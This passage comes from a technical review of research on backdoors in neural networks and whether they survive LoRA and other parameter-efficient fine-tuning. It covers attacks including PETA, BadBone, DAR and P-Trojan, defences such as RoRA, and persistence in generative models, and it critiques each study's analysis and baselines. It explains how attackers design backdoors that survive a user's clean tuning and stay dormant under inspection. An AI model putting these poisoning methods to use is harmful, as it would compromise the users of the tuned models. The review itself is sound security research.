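Luong and Chen trained with α = 16, using rank 8 on BERT and RoBERTa (a scale of 2) and rank 16 on LLaMA (a scale of 1). In the first case, the module would need 25 times the scale they used on BERT and RoBERTa, and 50 times the scale they used on LLaMA. In the second case, the threshold is exactly 2, so a slightly larger scale would be enough.

Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, reached a similar idea by a different method. They model the tokens in an attention network as interacting particles and LoRA as a small low-rank disturbance. Their analysis suggests that the network shifts abruptly from remembering to forgetting as the disturbance grows, and that another abrupt change depends on the network's depth. The model concerns forgetting in general and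 does not include a backdoor.

### A reversed inequality

The derivation above treats ρ_bd as the exact strength of the base's push for one triggered input. Luong and Chen's assumption is weaker:

c·W₀x̃ ≤ −ρ_bd‖c‖σ_pre

This means the backdoor is at least as strong as ρ_bd indicates, and it may be much stronger. The proof in the appendix instead needs an upper limit on the backdoor's strength. It cites the same assumption but writes the inequality with ≥, so the proposition as stated does not follow.

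In the first invented case, suppose that ρ_bd = 0.5 is a valid lower limit but the base's actual push is 0.9. A scale of 60 is above the supposed threshold of 50, but the update can contribute at most 60 × 0.2 / 20 = 0.6, in units of ‖c‖σ_pre. The margin is then at most −0.3, so the backdoor still works. The true threshold for this input is 90.

There are two ways to repair the result. One is to use the exact value of ρ_bd for each input, but then the threshold for a whole test set depends on the input with the strongest backdoor response. The other is to set ρ_bd = 1, since a matrix cannot map an input of length 1 to an output longer than its largest singular value. This is safe for every input but doubles the thresholds in the table to 100 and 4.

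A scale above the repaired threshold guarantees that the correct label beats the attacker's target, but a lower scale doesn't prove that the backdoor will survive. The formula assumes the least favourable alignment that the limits allow, so a module whose scale is far below s* may still stop the trigger from working. With more than two classes, a third label may win even when the correct label beats the target.

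### How strong LoRA's updates are

Luong and Chen measured the largest singular value of the LoRA update and of the pretrained matrix in each layer of their BERT and RoBERTa models, and found that the update's value was far smaller in every layer. They conclude that standard LoRA rarely reaches the strength it needs to suppress a trigger. But they did not estimate ρ_bd, ρ_cl or ρ_tr for any real model, so they measured only one factor of s*. If a trigger uses weak directions of the base, ρ_bd is small and even a weak update could outweigh it.

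The comparison also lacks a control, because Luong and Chen did not measure the update from full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning often weakened these backdoors, so if strength explains the difference between the methods, its update should be much stronger than LoRA's. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning makes only small changes to a matrix's existing singular vectors and values, and does not produce the intruder dimensions seen with LoRA. If the same is true of poisoned models, full fine-tuning weakens backdoors by some means other than strength, perhaps by changing the weights that the trigger uses.

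The two sets of measurements on LoRA are compatible. Singular values typically fall off quickly, so an update can be much weaker than the base's first direction and still add an intruder dimension that ranks in the top ten. The update's strength also depends on training. Shuttleworth and colleagues saw the intruder dimensions grow as training went on, and their number rose with dataset size before levelling off. LoRA itself therefore does not fix the ratio between the strengths of the base and the update.

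Luong and Chen's second measurement was of alignment. For each layer, they recorded the highest cosine similarity between the update's strongest direction and any of the 32 strongest directions of the pretrained matrix. Cosine similarity is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. The values were generally low but clearly above zero. Luong and Chen worry that this overlap includes directions the trigger uses, so that scaling up the update would also amplify the trigger.

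However, some overlap is expected by chance. Both models have a width of 1,024, and in that many dimensions, the highest similarity between a random direction and any of 32 perpendicular ones is about 0.07. The comparison also doesn't identify which of the base's directions respond to the trigger. To find out, Luong and Chen could have passed clean and triggered versions of the same sentences through the update and measured the difference, which is what ρ_tr describes.

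### RoRA

Luong and Chen then designed a method, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), to change each part of the threshold. It makes three additions to LoRA:

1. During tuning, it randomly drops a share p of the pretrained weights, usually 10%. The update then has to carry more of the clean task itself, which should raise ρ_cl.
2. It adds a penalty, λ(‖UᵀB‖² + ‖AV‖²), where U and V hold the singular vectors of the frozen matrix. This should keep the update away from the base's directions and lower ρ_tr.
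3. After training, it multiplies the update in each of the top three layers by σ_pre/σ_Δ, which makes its largest singular value equal to the base's. Kim and colleagues' Obliviate defence also amplifies the module's weights.

The tests used the rare-string and sentence triggers, and the base models were poisoned with the same proxy datasets that Zhao and colleagues used. Across the twelve settings below, plain LoRA left an ASR between 84.20% and 100%.

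| Base | Trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, RoRA | CR, full | CR, RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare string | 77.63% | 7.48% | 43.17% | 2.70% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.24% | 10.45% | 27.72% | 1.46% |
| RoBERTa | Rare string | 13.75% | 6.49% | 46.08% | 7.28% |
| RoBERTa | Sentence | 9.35% | 17.05% | 20.30% | 4.78% |
| LLaMA | Rare string | 33.66% | 2.31% | 99.58% | 4.37% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.19% | 11.88% | 90.23% | 10.19% |

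RoRA left a lower ASR than full fine-tuning in eleven of the twelve settings. On SST-2 with BERT and the rare string, its ASR was 7.48%, about what the model's ordinary errors would produce given its clean accuracy of 92.46%. Clean accuracy was usually within one percentage point of plain LoRA's, and the largest drop was from 95.94% to 93.74%, for LLaMA on SST-2. The extra computation lengthened each training step by at most 17%.

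The comparison mixes two sets of poisoned bases and favours Luong and Chen's own runs, as in their tests of other LoRA variants. This bias is much too small to explain the gaps between RoRA and plain LoRA, but some of the smaller gaps between RoRA and full fine-tuning could disappear in a fair comparison.

RoRA did less well on CoLA, the grammar dataset. With the sentence trigger, the ASR was 60.06% on BERT and 74.90% on RoBERTa, where clean accuracy also fell to 79.39%, about six points below full fine-tuning. With the rare string, the ASR on BERT was only 4.85%, but this is hard to count as a success because the attacker's target is probably the correct label for most sentences that contain a stray string. The model labels about 95% of these sentences acceptable, so the string seems to have no effect on its predictions.

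### Which part of RoRA does the work

On SST-2, Luong and Chen tested dropout and the penalty separately:

| Base and trigger | Plain LoRA | Dropout only | Penalty only | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, rare string | 99.74% | 10.34% | 13.42% | 6.49% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 87.09% | 65.68% | 93.84% | 17.05% |
| LLaMA, rare string | 100% | 22.99% | 77.45% | 2.31% |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 12.76% | 98.35% | 11.88% |

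Dropout alone accounts for most of the improvement in three of the four rows. This supports the idea that a module outweighs the trigger when it has to learn the task more thoroughly. It also fits the classification loss, because a base with some weights missing makes more errors, which keeps the corrections from shrinking. However, Luong and Chen did not measure ρ_cl before and after, so dropout may work in some other way.

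The penalty did almost nothing against the sentence trigger, and a theorem in *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2025) may explain why. To prevent forgetting, *OPLoRA* keeps the LoRA update orthogonal to the k strongest input and output directions of the base matrix W₀. It proves that the tuned matrix W′ then acts on those directions exactly as W₀ did, so if W₀ maps v₁ to σ₁u₁, W′ does too. A penalty of this kind would therefore protect any part of the backdoor that lies in those directions, because an update can cancel the base's response to a trigger only if it acts on the same directions.

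The penalty's formula raises a further doubt. As written, U and V contain all the singular vectors. For a square matrix, multiplying B by Uᵀ then leaves its norm unchanged, and the penalty equals λ(‖B‖² + ‖A‖²). This is ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the update without steering it in any direction. The penalty could steer the update only if U and V contained just the leading singular vectors. In the tests, the strength of the penalty mattered little. With LLaMA, the ASR stayed below 3.2% for every λ from 1 to 20.

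The table has no row for rescaling alone, but Luong and Chen ran a similar, separate experiment with LLaMA and the rare string. They trained an ordinary LoRA module and multiplied its update by increasingly large factors. The ASR stayed near its maximum at small and moderate scales, then dropped sharply. At a scale of 128, clean accuracy also fell. With RoRA's training, the ASR dropped at a much smaller scale.

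This is the best evidence for the theory. The update was trained only on clean data, and scaling it up, with no other change, eventually made it outweigh the trigger. In at least this setting, the module already pointed in a useful direction but was too weak.

The scale that RoRA chooses is harder to justify. The rule s = σ_pre/σ_Δ gives a scale above s* only if ρ_eff is greater than ρ_bd. In the first invented case, it gives 20, but the required scale is 50. Luong and Chen defend the rule by assuming that their training brings ρ_eff close to 1. That would require every input of a class to point in nearly the direction that the update amplifies most, which is unlikely for real text. The rule is better understood as a rough guess that worked in these tests.

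### How much rank still matters

The scaling experiment is also relevant to Luong and Chen's claim about rank. LLaMA's module had rank 16, so a rank-16 update can suppress this backdoor without any increase in rank. RoRA's rank-8 modules on BERT and RoBERTa also support the conclusion that a low rank does not by itself prevent a module from suppressing a trigger.

A low rank may still make suppression of the backdoor less likely in ordinary training, since models tuned at lower ranks also forgot less in tests by Biderman and colleagues. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that a LLaMA2-7B model tuned with LoRA at rank 2,048 had no intruder dimensions and looked much like a fully tuned model.

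Separating the two causes would require varying the rank of plain LoRA while holding the strength of its update fixed. Luong and Chen varied rank only for RoRA, on RoBERTa with the rare string. The ASR stayed low at ranks 4 to 32 and rose slightly at 64. Because they kept α at 16, the scale during training fell from 4 to 0.25 as rank rose from 4 to 64, so the test changed both rank and scale.

They also varied α at rank 8. The ASR was around or below 10% for values from 16 to 64 but jumped to 69.2% at 128. Training with a larger scale therefore does not have the same effect as multiplying the finished update, probably because the optimiser arrives at a different update.

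### Where the theory stops

The threshold applies to one linear classifier, while LoRA changes matrices throughout a deep network. In a Transformer, an early attention layer may detect the trigger and pass a signal that later layers turn into a label. The formula can't be applied to that early layer because it has no margin. Luong and Chen acknowledge that their analysis is linearised.

Their explanation of why LoRA's update is weak also assumes that the base model is already accurate on the user's task. The LLaMA bases poisoned with IMDB were not accurate on SST-2, so LoRA had to supply nearly all of the accuracy. That should have raised ρ_cl, but the backdoor survived at full strength.

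RoRA's results depend on settings whose effect on ASR a real user could not check. With 5% dropout instead of 10%, the ASR on LLaMA was 54.13%. With 30%, it rose sharply, and clean accuracy fell to 88.63%. Luong and Chen could measure ASR because they had the trigger, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

Adding RoRA to other forms of LoRA had mixed results. On RoBERTa, it brought the ASR of PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA below 33% in all twelve tests on SST-2 and CR. On LLaMA, the ASR stayed above 50% in six of the twelve tests. With PiSSA and the sentence trigger on CR, the ASR fell only from 98.75% to 94.39%. Because PiSSA starts from the poisoned base's largest components, its update is strong from the beginning but may also include the trigger's directions.

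Task dominance leaves the poisoned component in the model, and further training could weaken the clean signal that suppresses it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports a related weakness for backdoors stored in LoRA modules. After defences had cut the ASR to 0%, an attack using five examples restored it to 100% within one epoch.

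## Backdoors designed with the user's tuning in mind

Naibin Gu and colleagues (2023) report that PEFT makes a backdoor easy to forget because the attacker has so few parameters in which to store it. This seems to contradict the studies of poisoned bases. Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary poisoning survives PEFT almost intact and that full fine-tuning weakens it.

The two results concern backdoors stored in different parameters. In Gu and colleagues' setting, as Hong and Wang (2023) describe it in *Fewer is More*, the attacker poisons the module and publishes it, and the user continues training from those weights (situation C). Zhao and colleagues stored the backdoor in the frozen base (situation B). Both findings fit the rule that clean training can erase a backdoor only from parameters it changes.

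An attacker can plan for the user's tuning whether the backdoor is in a module or in the base model. Gu and colleagues did this for modules, and later attackers did it for base models.

### Backdoors stored in the module

Gu and colleagues treat planting a backdoor as learning two tasks with one small set of parameters. The model learns the user's task from clean examples and the link between trigger and target from poisoned ones. They found that the two tasks converge at different speeds and argue that this imbalance can lead to forgetting.

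A plausible mechanism is that, under the classification loss, an example affects the parameters less as the model becomes more confident about it. If the module learns an obvious trigger early and the task much later, the later updates come almost entirely from the clean examples. The finished module performs well on both the task and the backdoor, but the user's training continues in the same direction without any poisoned examples to maintain the backdoor.

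The tasks can also pull the parameters in opposing directions. Let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss and g_b the gradient of the backdoor loss, both taken over the module's parameters. One step of the user's clean training at learning rate η changes the backdoor loss by about

−η g_c·g_b

If g_c = (3, 0) and g_b = (−1, 2), the dot product is −3, so each step raises the backdoor loss by 3η. If g_b were (0, 2), the step would leave the backdoor loss unchanged to a first approximation.

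Gu and colleagues strengthen the attack with gradient control, which balances the size of the gradients across layers within each task and prevents the two tasks' gradients from conflicting in direction. On sentiment classification and spam detection, this made the attack more effective than earlier methods in the same setting.

The calculation also indicates the limits of such a remedy, since it holds only for small steps from the attacker's finished parameters and for clean data like the attacker's. A user with different data has a different g_c, and a long training run moves the parameters out of the region where the approximation is good.

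### Simulating the user's module

Hong and Wang's attack, PETA (parameter-efficient trojan attack), applies the same foresight to the base. An attacker who poisons a base in the ordinary way trains it until the backdoor works, then publishes it without knowing how a user's module will affect it. PETA includes a stand-in for that module in the attacker's training, which gives two nested problems:

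min over θ of L_atk(θ, δ*(θ)), where δ*(θ) = arg min over δ of L_peft(θ, δ)

θ denotes the base model's weights and δ the module's parameters. The inner problem simulates the user by training the module on clean examples with the base fixed. The outer problem trains the base so that, with that module attached, clean examples get their correct labels and triggered ones get the target label. The attacker then discards the simulated module and publishes the base. The user attaches a new, randomly initialised module and never sees a poisoned example.

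As an invented example, suppose the trigger adds 3 to the score for "negative" and the words of a positive review add 1 to the score for "positive". The base model then outputs "negative", as the attacker intended. If the user's module raises the words' contribution to 5, the model outputs "positive" and the backdoor fails. An attacker who trains with a simulated module in place would see this failure and strengthen the trigger until it added more than 5.

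Solving the nested problem exactly would mean retraining the module after every change to the base. Hong and Wang instead alternate, updating the module with the base fixed and then the base with the module fixed. This omits part of the outer problem's gradient, which in full is

dL_atk/dθ = ∂L_atk/∂θ + (∂δ*/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L_atk/∂δ

The second term describes how a change to the base would alter the module the user ends up with. The alternating method drops this term, so the attacker trains the base alongside a plausible module without calculating how each change to the base would affect the user's training.

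### PETA against poisoned tuning data

Hong and Wang tested PETA on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, adapters and prefix-tuning, each training 0.5% of the model's parameters. The datasets were SST-2, AG's News and Offenseval, a set of social-media posts labelled offensive or not. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a rewriting of the text in Biblical style and a syntactic template. They measured attack success only on inputs outside the target class.

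For comparison, they left the base clean and poisoned 25% of the data used to tune the module. Averaged over the nine combinations of dataset and trigger, the results were:

| Module | Poisoned data, ASR | Poisoned data, clean accuracy | PETA, ASR | PETA, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 98.4% | 88.9% | 90.7% | 88.8% |
| Adapters | 98.9% | 88.7% | 98.3% | 88.6% |
| Prefix-tuning | 90.4% | 73.8% | 99.3% | 86.4% |

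With LoRA and adapters, PETA was no more effective than poisoning the data, but it usually achieved a similar ASR without putting poisoned examples in the user's training set. It had a clear advantage with prefix-tuning, where prefixes trained on poisoned data learned the task badly. Hong and Wang conclude that prefixes lack the capacity to learn both a task and a backdoor.

However, PETA also leaves the prefix less to learn, because the attacker has trained the whole base on clean examples of the same task. On SST-2, users who tuned a PETA base with only eight examples per class reached clean accuracies of 83% to 89%. The PETA bases, like those poisoned by Zhao and colleagues, were close to finished classifiers. In the main tests, the simulation even used the same clean examples as the user.

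LoRA's lower average comes from a single failure. With the style trigger on AG's News, the ASR was 33.15% after the user's tuning. It rose to 99.72% when Hong and Wang removed the LoRA module and kept only the trained classification layer, so the module had masked a backdoor that was still intact in the base model. A longer initial phase of poisoning raised the ASR with the module attached to about 99.5%, so the failure depended on the attacker's settings. The failure doesn't appear in Hong and Wang's summary of the results, which compares the best of the three modules for each attack.

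They also compared PETA with POR and with an attack that poisons a base model layer by layer. On SST-2 with the sentence trigger, PETA's ASR was 100%, against 31.36% for POR and 66.85% for the layerwise attack. But users updated every weight in the POR and layerwise tests, and only 0.5% of weights in the PETA test. Updating so few weights is an advantage for a backdoor in frozen weights, though Hong and Wang treat it as a handicap for PETA. Other researchers have found that POR survives PEFT well.

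### What foresight adds

The fairest test compares PETA with a base that the attacker poisoned on the same data without simulating a module. Hong and Wang (2023) added this control in *PETA*, a shorter version of the work. In the first four rows of the table, the attacker knows the user's dataset and uses the style trigger. In the last two, the attacker uses rare strings as triggers and prepares the base on one topic-classification dataset, and the user tunes it on another. TweetTopic contains social-media posts sorted by topic.

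| User's module and data | Poisoned tuning data | Poisoned base, no simulation | PETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, Offenseval | 85.95% | 81.58% | 87.24% |
| Adapters, Offenseval | 78.03% | 84.65% | 96.61% |
| LoRA, AG's News | 98.86% | 99.60% | 99.75% |
| Adapters, AG's News | 98.82% | 99.77% | 99.91% |
| LoRA, AG's News to TweetTopic | Not tested | 86.67% | 100% |
| LoRA, TweetTopic to AG's News | Not tested | 91.16% | 98.79% |

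PETA had the highest ASR in every row, but it could improve little on AG's News, where ordinary poisoning already exceeded 99%. It gained 6 to 13 points in the other four settings. Clean accuracy differed little, so the simulation mainly made an already successful attack more reliable.

The first column understates how effective poisoned tuning data can be. For each case, Hong and Wang chose the smallest poisoned share that matched PETA's clean accuracy, which favours PETA in the ASR comparison.

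The attacker's other choices mattered about as much as the simulation. In the last two rows, BadNet with changed labels, a different way of poisoning the base, had ASRs of 95.83% and 95.32% without any simulation. Part of PETA's advantage over the control could therefore come from how the attacker picks and labels the poisoned examples. The same triggers had ASRs of 0.56% and 4.42% on a base that Hong and Wang had fine-tuned only on clean data, so the triggers' damage to the text explains almost none of the effect.

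The figures also differ greatly between the two versions of the work. In the longer version, BadNet's ASR from AG's News to TweetTopic was 42.68%, which made PETA's 99.88% look like a large advance. In the shorter version, BadNet's ASR was 95.83%. The versions may have applied the trigger differently, but a baseline that can change by 53 points is a weak basis for measuring a gain of 4 points. Neither version reports the spread across repeated runs.

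Hong and Wang attribute PETA's success to bilevel optimisation, which they say "orthogonalizes" the backdoor and the module, so tuning the module barely affects the link between trigger and target. Two results support the claim that clean tuning has a limited effect. With the syntactic trigger and LoRA on SST-2, the ASR was 99.69% after tuning on eight examples per class and 95.82% after tuning on the full clean set. When they removed the LoRA modules or adapters, the ASR stayed the same or rose.

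The PETA experiments did not measure any angle between the module's update and the directions the trigger uses, and they did not run the same tests on an ordinarily poisoned base. Such a base might give the same results without bilevel training, because its weights never change during the user's tuning. All the experiments used RoBERTa-base classifiers, and attacks built to persist in generative models raise further questions of measurement.

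### When the attacker guesses wrongly

PETA requires the attacker to guess the user's module type, task and, ideally, data. Mistaking LoRA for adapters, or the reverse, made little difference. On SST-2 with the style trigger, the ASR was 96.61% when the attacker simulated LoRA and the user chose adapters, and 96.71% in the reverse case.

Hong and Wang report that when the user trained LoRA on Offenseval, PETA had an ASR of 96.28% with a base prepared using simulated adapters, compared with 87.24% with one prepared using simulated LoRA. If accurate simulation were what made PETA effective, matching the user's method should have produced the higher ASR. How strongly the backdoor is planted may matter more than how closely the simulation matches the user's method.

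Prefix-tuning is the exception, as bases prepared with a simulated prefix had ASRs of only 25.46% when the user tuned with LoRA and 39.22% with adapters. When Hong and Wang removed the prefix, the ASR for the style trigger on SST-2 fell from 97.64% to 53.70%, whereas removing LoRA or adapters never lowered it. They suggest that the classification layer trained with a prefix no longer suits the base's own representations. The attacker's training may also have made the backdoor depend on activations that only a prefix supplies. In either case, simulating the wrong module can produce a weaker backdoor than simulating none.

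In the opposite mismatch, where users trained prefixes on bases prepared for LoRA or adapters, the ASR was at least 93%, but clean accuracy on SST-2 fell to 80% to 82%. Hong and Wang call these classifiers nonfunctional, which is too strong for a two-class task, though a user who expected about 90% might well reject them.

Transfer between datasets also clearly failed in one case. After the user tuned LoRA on IMDB, whose reviews are much longer, a base prepared on SST-2 with the sentence trigger had an ASR of 20.10%, compared with 98.87% for BadNet. Hong and Wang inserted BadNet's rare string five times into each IMDB review and their own sentence only once, so the comparison partly reflects how much of the text the trigger occupied. PETA's ASR was 100% in the transfer from long reviews to short ones.

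### Unfreezing part of the base

If the backdoor survives because its weights are frozen, training some of those weights should weaken it. Hong and Wang tested this on SST-2 by removing the module from selected layers of the PETA base and unfreezing weights in those layers. The rest of the model kept its frozen weights and modules.

With LoRA and the syntactic trigger, unfreezing the last layers gave these results:

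| Layers unfrozen | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.82% | 91.38% |
| Last 1 | 80.14% | 90.77% |
| Last 2 | 65.78% | 90.39% |
| Last 3 | 74.75% | 90.06% |
| Last 4 | 68.94% | 89.68% |
| Last 5 | 56.21% | 87.81% |

The ASR fell unevenly as the user retrained more of the model. Unfreezing only the attention weights in layer 7 of RoBERTa-base's 12 layers lowered it much further than unfreezing the last five layers entirely. The best layer to unfreeze was usually between 7 and 10. This fits the view that the location of the trained parameters matters more than their number, and it is direct evidence that the frozen weights carry the backdoor.

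Unfreezing a layer as a defence has the same practical problem as RoRA. Hong and Wang found large differences in ASR between layers but almost none in clean accuracy, so a user who doesn't know the trigger could not tell whether unfreezing layer 7 had removed the backdoor or whether another layer would have worked better. The defence would be easier to use if the same few layers worked for every base model and trigger, but the tests covered one base model and one dataset.

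### One poisoned backbone for many image prompts

In computer vision, users often reuse one frozen model, called the backbone, with a separate prompt for each task. A backdoor stored in a prompt affects only users of that prompt. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *BADBONE*, poison the backbone instead, so that the prompts that users train themselves inherit the backdoor.

The prompts are borders of trained pixels, like those that Huang and colleagues studied. The backbone keeps its 1,000 output classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a fixed mapping assigns some of them to the classes of the new task. Like PETA, BadBone alternates between training a stand-in for the user's module and poisoning the frozen part. The poisoning loss has three terms:

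ℓ = γ ℓ_trigger + β ℓ_clean + α ℓ_pretrain

The first loss trains the model to give the target answer on triggered images with the simulated prompt. The second preserves accuracy on clean images from the user's task, and the third preserves accuracy on ImageNet. All three were necessary. With ℓ_trigger alone, the ASR was 100%, but accuracy on the ten-class task was 10.48%, about chance, which the user would have noticed at once.

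The trigger was a small white square in the corner. The table gives the results for ResNet50, a common convolutional network, after a user trained a new prompt on clean data:

| Task | Clean backbone, accuracy | Clean backbone, ASR | Poisoned backbone, accuracy | Poisoned backbone, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.58% | 12.44% | 91.04% | 98.66% |
| SVHN | 57.91% | 22.96% | 93.16% | 99.19% |
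| EuroSAT | 75.68% | 10.68% | 95.48% | 96.92% |

The poisoned backbone was far better at each task than the clean one, because the attacker had trained all its weights on clean images from that task. A user who compared the two by prompting them would choose the poisoned one. The sign of tampering is a drop in ImageNet accuracy from 76.15% to about 72%.

The backdoor also worked when the user trained a square patch as the prompt instead of a border, with an ASR of 97.28% on ResNet18, a smaller network. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backbone on STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97.64%. They report the same figure for a backbone prepared on CIFAR-10 itself, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. With a dataset of faces, the ASR was 79.26%, but the user's accuracy was 11.50%, so the backbone was useless for the task.

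BadBone is also designed to keep the backdoor dormant until the user adds a prompt, so that inspecting the downloaded backbone won't reveal it. To test this, Yang and colleagues put the trigger on ImageNet images and ran the backbone without a prompt. The ASR was 0.10%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, and the error rates matched those of clean backbones to two decimal places.

These error rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the results. The poisoned ResNet50 misclassified about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images, but its reported error on images with the trigger was only 24.16%. The trigger, a white square, should not improve accuracy, so the table may repeat the clean backbone's figures. The test also both removed the prompt and replaced the task's images with ImageNet's. Testing triggered CIFAR-10 images without a prompt would have shown more directly whether the prompt activates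 the backdoor.

Yang and colleagues argue that simpler optimisation cannot capture how the prompt and the backdoor interact, but they compare BadBone only with clean backbones. They do not test a backbone poisoned without a simulated prompt, which PETA used as a control. The nearest evidence comes from varying the number of alternations. On ResNet18, the ASR was 79.72% after one alternation and 97.64% after two. The gain could come from the updated prompt or from the extra round of poisoning, since the second alternation added both.

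In one of Yang and colleagues' defence tests, pruning suspicious channels, the network's internal feature detectors, removed the backdoor from ResNet18 but cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 77.52% to 52.10%. The user lost little more than the extra accuracy that the attacker had supplied, since a clean ResNet18 with a prompt reaches only 54.10%. Yang and colleagues, however, count the result as a failure to preserve usefulness.

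BadBone also depends on the user using the attacker's mapping from ImageNet classes to task classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a different mapping may weaken the attack, but they expect users with little expertise to follow the provider's instructions. That is plausible, but needing a particular mapping makes BadBone a narrower threat than a backdoor that works with any tuning.

### Triggers that already occur in clean data

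Clean data contain no examples of most triggers, so whether those triggers fade or survive depends on which weights training changes. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose triggers that do occur in clean data, creating what they call a support-persistent backdoor. Their method, DAR, finds a pattern that many ordinary images already share and relabels those images as the target class without changing their pixels. At test time, the attacker imposes the pattern on any image. The spatial version uses a small patch, and the frequency version uses broad variations in brightness and colour.

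DAR is designed to survive distillation on clean images, with the poisoned model as the teacher. On ImageNet, the BadNets trigger had an ASR of 99.11% in the teacher and 0.11% in the student, while frequency DAR had an ASR of 100% in the teacher and 96.65% in the student. Many of the clean images contained DAR's pattern, and the student trained on them with the teacher's corrupted answers. None contained BadNets' artificial patch.

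The prompt-tuning experiment tested something else. Lee and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and trained only a prompt or similar small module on 16 ImageNet images per class:

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, an attack designed for CLIP | 73.26% | 99.96% |
| BadNets | 71.68% | 99.79% |
| Frequency DAR | 72.70% | 99.80% |
| Spatial DAR | 71.29% | 87.40% |

Here the backdoor enters through the module during tuning, so this tests planting, as in situation A. No user trained the module further. The BadNets result also suggests that a naturally occurring pattern offers no advantage at this stage, since an artificial patch worked equally well.

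Such a pattern probably would not help a backdoor survive a user's own tuning. In distillation, the teacher's answers repeat the false link, but in ordinary tuning, images that contain the pattern carry their correct labels, which contradict it. One result from Lee and colleagues points this way. Their students learned partly from the teacher and partly from the true labels, and when the teacher's weight fell from 0.7 to 0.5, spatial DAR's ASR dropped from 94.83% to 52.51%, though frequency DAR's fell only from 98.96% to 94.82%.

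After direct fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's clean training data, Frequency DAR had an ASR of 99.8% in ResNet50 but only 3.0% in ResNet18, where clean accuracy also fell to 54.7%. Testing the backdoor in situation C would require training the poisoned CLIP prompt further on correctly labelled images and measuring the ASR again.

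## Persistence tests on generative models and agents

Nearly all the evidence that a poisoned base keeps its backdoor under PEFT comes from classifiers. Many LoRA users now tune text-generating models or agents (models that call tools and run commands). Concern about persistent backdoors in such models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which found that some backdoors survived safety training.

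No published study appears to have tuned the same poisoned generative model on the same clean data by both LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* states as a general rule that full fine-tuning makes a model forget more than LoRA does, but its experiments use backdoors that tie a trigger to a label. The persistence studies on generative models and agents either used one kind of later tuning or did not separate the two in their main results, so they can show that a backdoor survived or faded, but not which method would have preserved more of it.

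### A sentiment backdoor after code and mathematics

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the user's training with full fine-tuning and with a variant that freezes part of the model. They did not run LoRA, so their results cannot be used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

The experiment used a version of SST-2 poisoned so that a trigger made the model refuse to answer instead of classifying the review. The base models were small versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA3.2 (1 billion). The simulated user then tuned each model twice on clean data, first on SST-2 as a clean-up, then on MBPP (short programming problems) and GSM8K (mathematics word problems) with some clean SST-2 examples mixed in.

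Their attack, P-Trojan, chooses trigger tokens for which the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss point in similar directions. Clean training should then reinforce the backdoor, which is also the hope behind gradient control for modules. The comparison attacks were BadNet with rare tokens, a BadNet variant with a trigger trained only to produce the target output, and BadEdit, which edits the model's weights directly. The table gives the ASR at release, after the clean-up and after the second round:

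| Attack | Qwen2.5 1.5B | LLaMA3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46% / 0% / 0% | 87% / 4% / 2% |
| BadNet, trained trigger | 100% / 4% / 17% | 100% / 77% / 29% |
| BadEdit | 53% / 54% / 52% | 49% / 53% / 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

Cui and colleagues credit BadEdit with nearly perfect persistence because they divide the final ASR by the initial one. But an ASR that stays near 50% may not come from a backdoor. BadEdit was run in its original set-up instead of with the refusal as its target. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels, and the ASR included reviews that already had that label, an unpoisoned model would also score about 50%. A weak attack would be consistent with *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, which found that weight-editing attacks lose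 much of their effect on modern open models.

P-Trojan's perfect scores depend on the SST-2 examples in the second round. Cui and colleagues tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Second round of tuning | ASR | SST-2 accuracy | GSM8K accuracy | MBPP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no SST-2 | 67% | 80.83% | 46% | 45.80% |
| All weights, SST-2 mixed in | 100% | 87.79% | 41% | 46.20% |
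| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 94.95% | 58.23% | 9.80% |

A user who continued training on only code and mathematics would have removed about a third of the backdoor's effect. Accuracy on SST-2 also fell, and mixing in clean SST-2 examples restored both the accuracy and the backdoor.

Of these experiments, the one in the last row comes closest to testing frozen weights in a generative model. All three runs started from the same poisoned base, and freezing part of it preserved the backdoor completely, as expected from the results on classifiers. However, the partly frozen model hardly learned to write code, which may explain some of the difference between the runs.

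The theory behind P-Trojan also gives a weaker guarantee than Cui and colleagues claim. They bound the backdoor loss after the user's tuning by

L_b(θ + δ) ≤ L_b(θ) + (β/2)Δ² − υΔG cos(g_b, g_c)

Here δ is the change in the weights, Δ is its maximum length, G is the upper limit on the length of the gradients, and β and υ are positive constants. The last factor is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. Cui and colleagues conclude that if the gradients are perfectly aligned, tuning cannot increase the backdoor loss. But the middle term grows with the square of Δ, so the conclusion holds only while Δ is at most 2υG/β, a limit that a long tuning run can exceed. The cosine also uses gradients on clean data from the poisoned task, not on code and mathematics, which is consistent with the drop to 67% when the user left SST-2 out.

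### Secrets the model has to reproduce

Two other studies planted backdoors that make a model output a long, exact string. Clean tuning erased the backdoor in one study but only part of it in the other.

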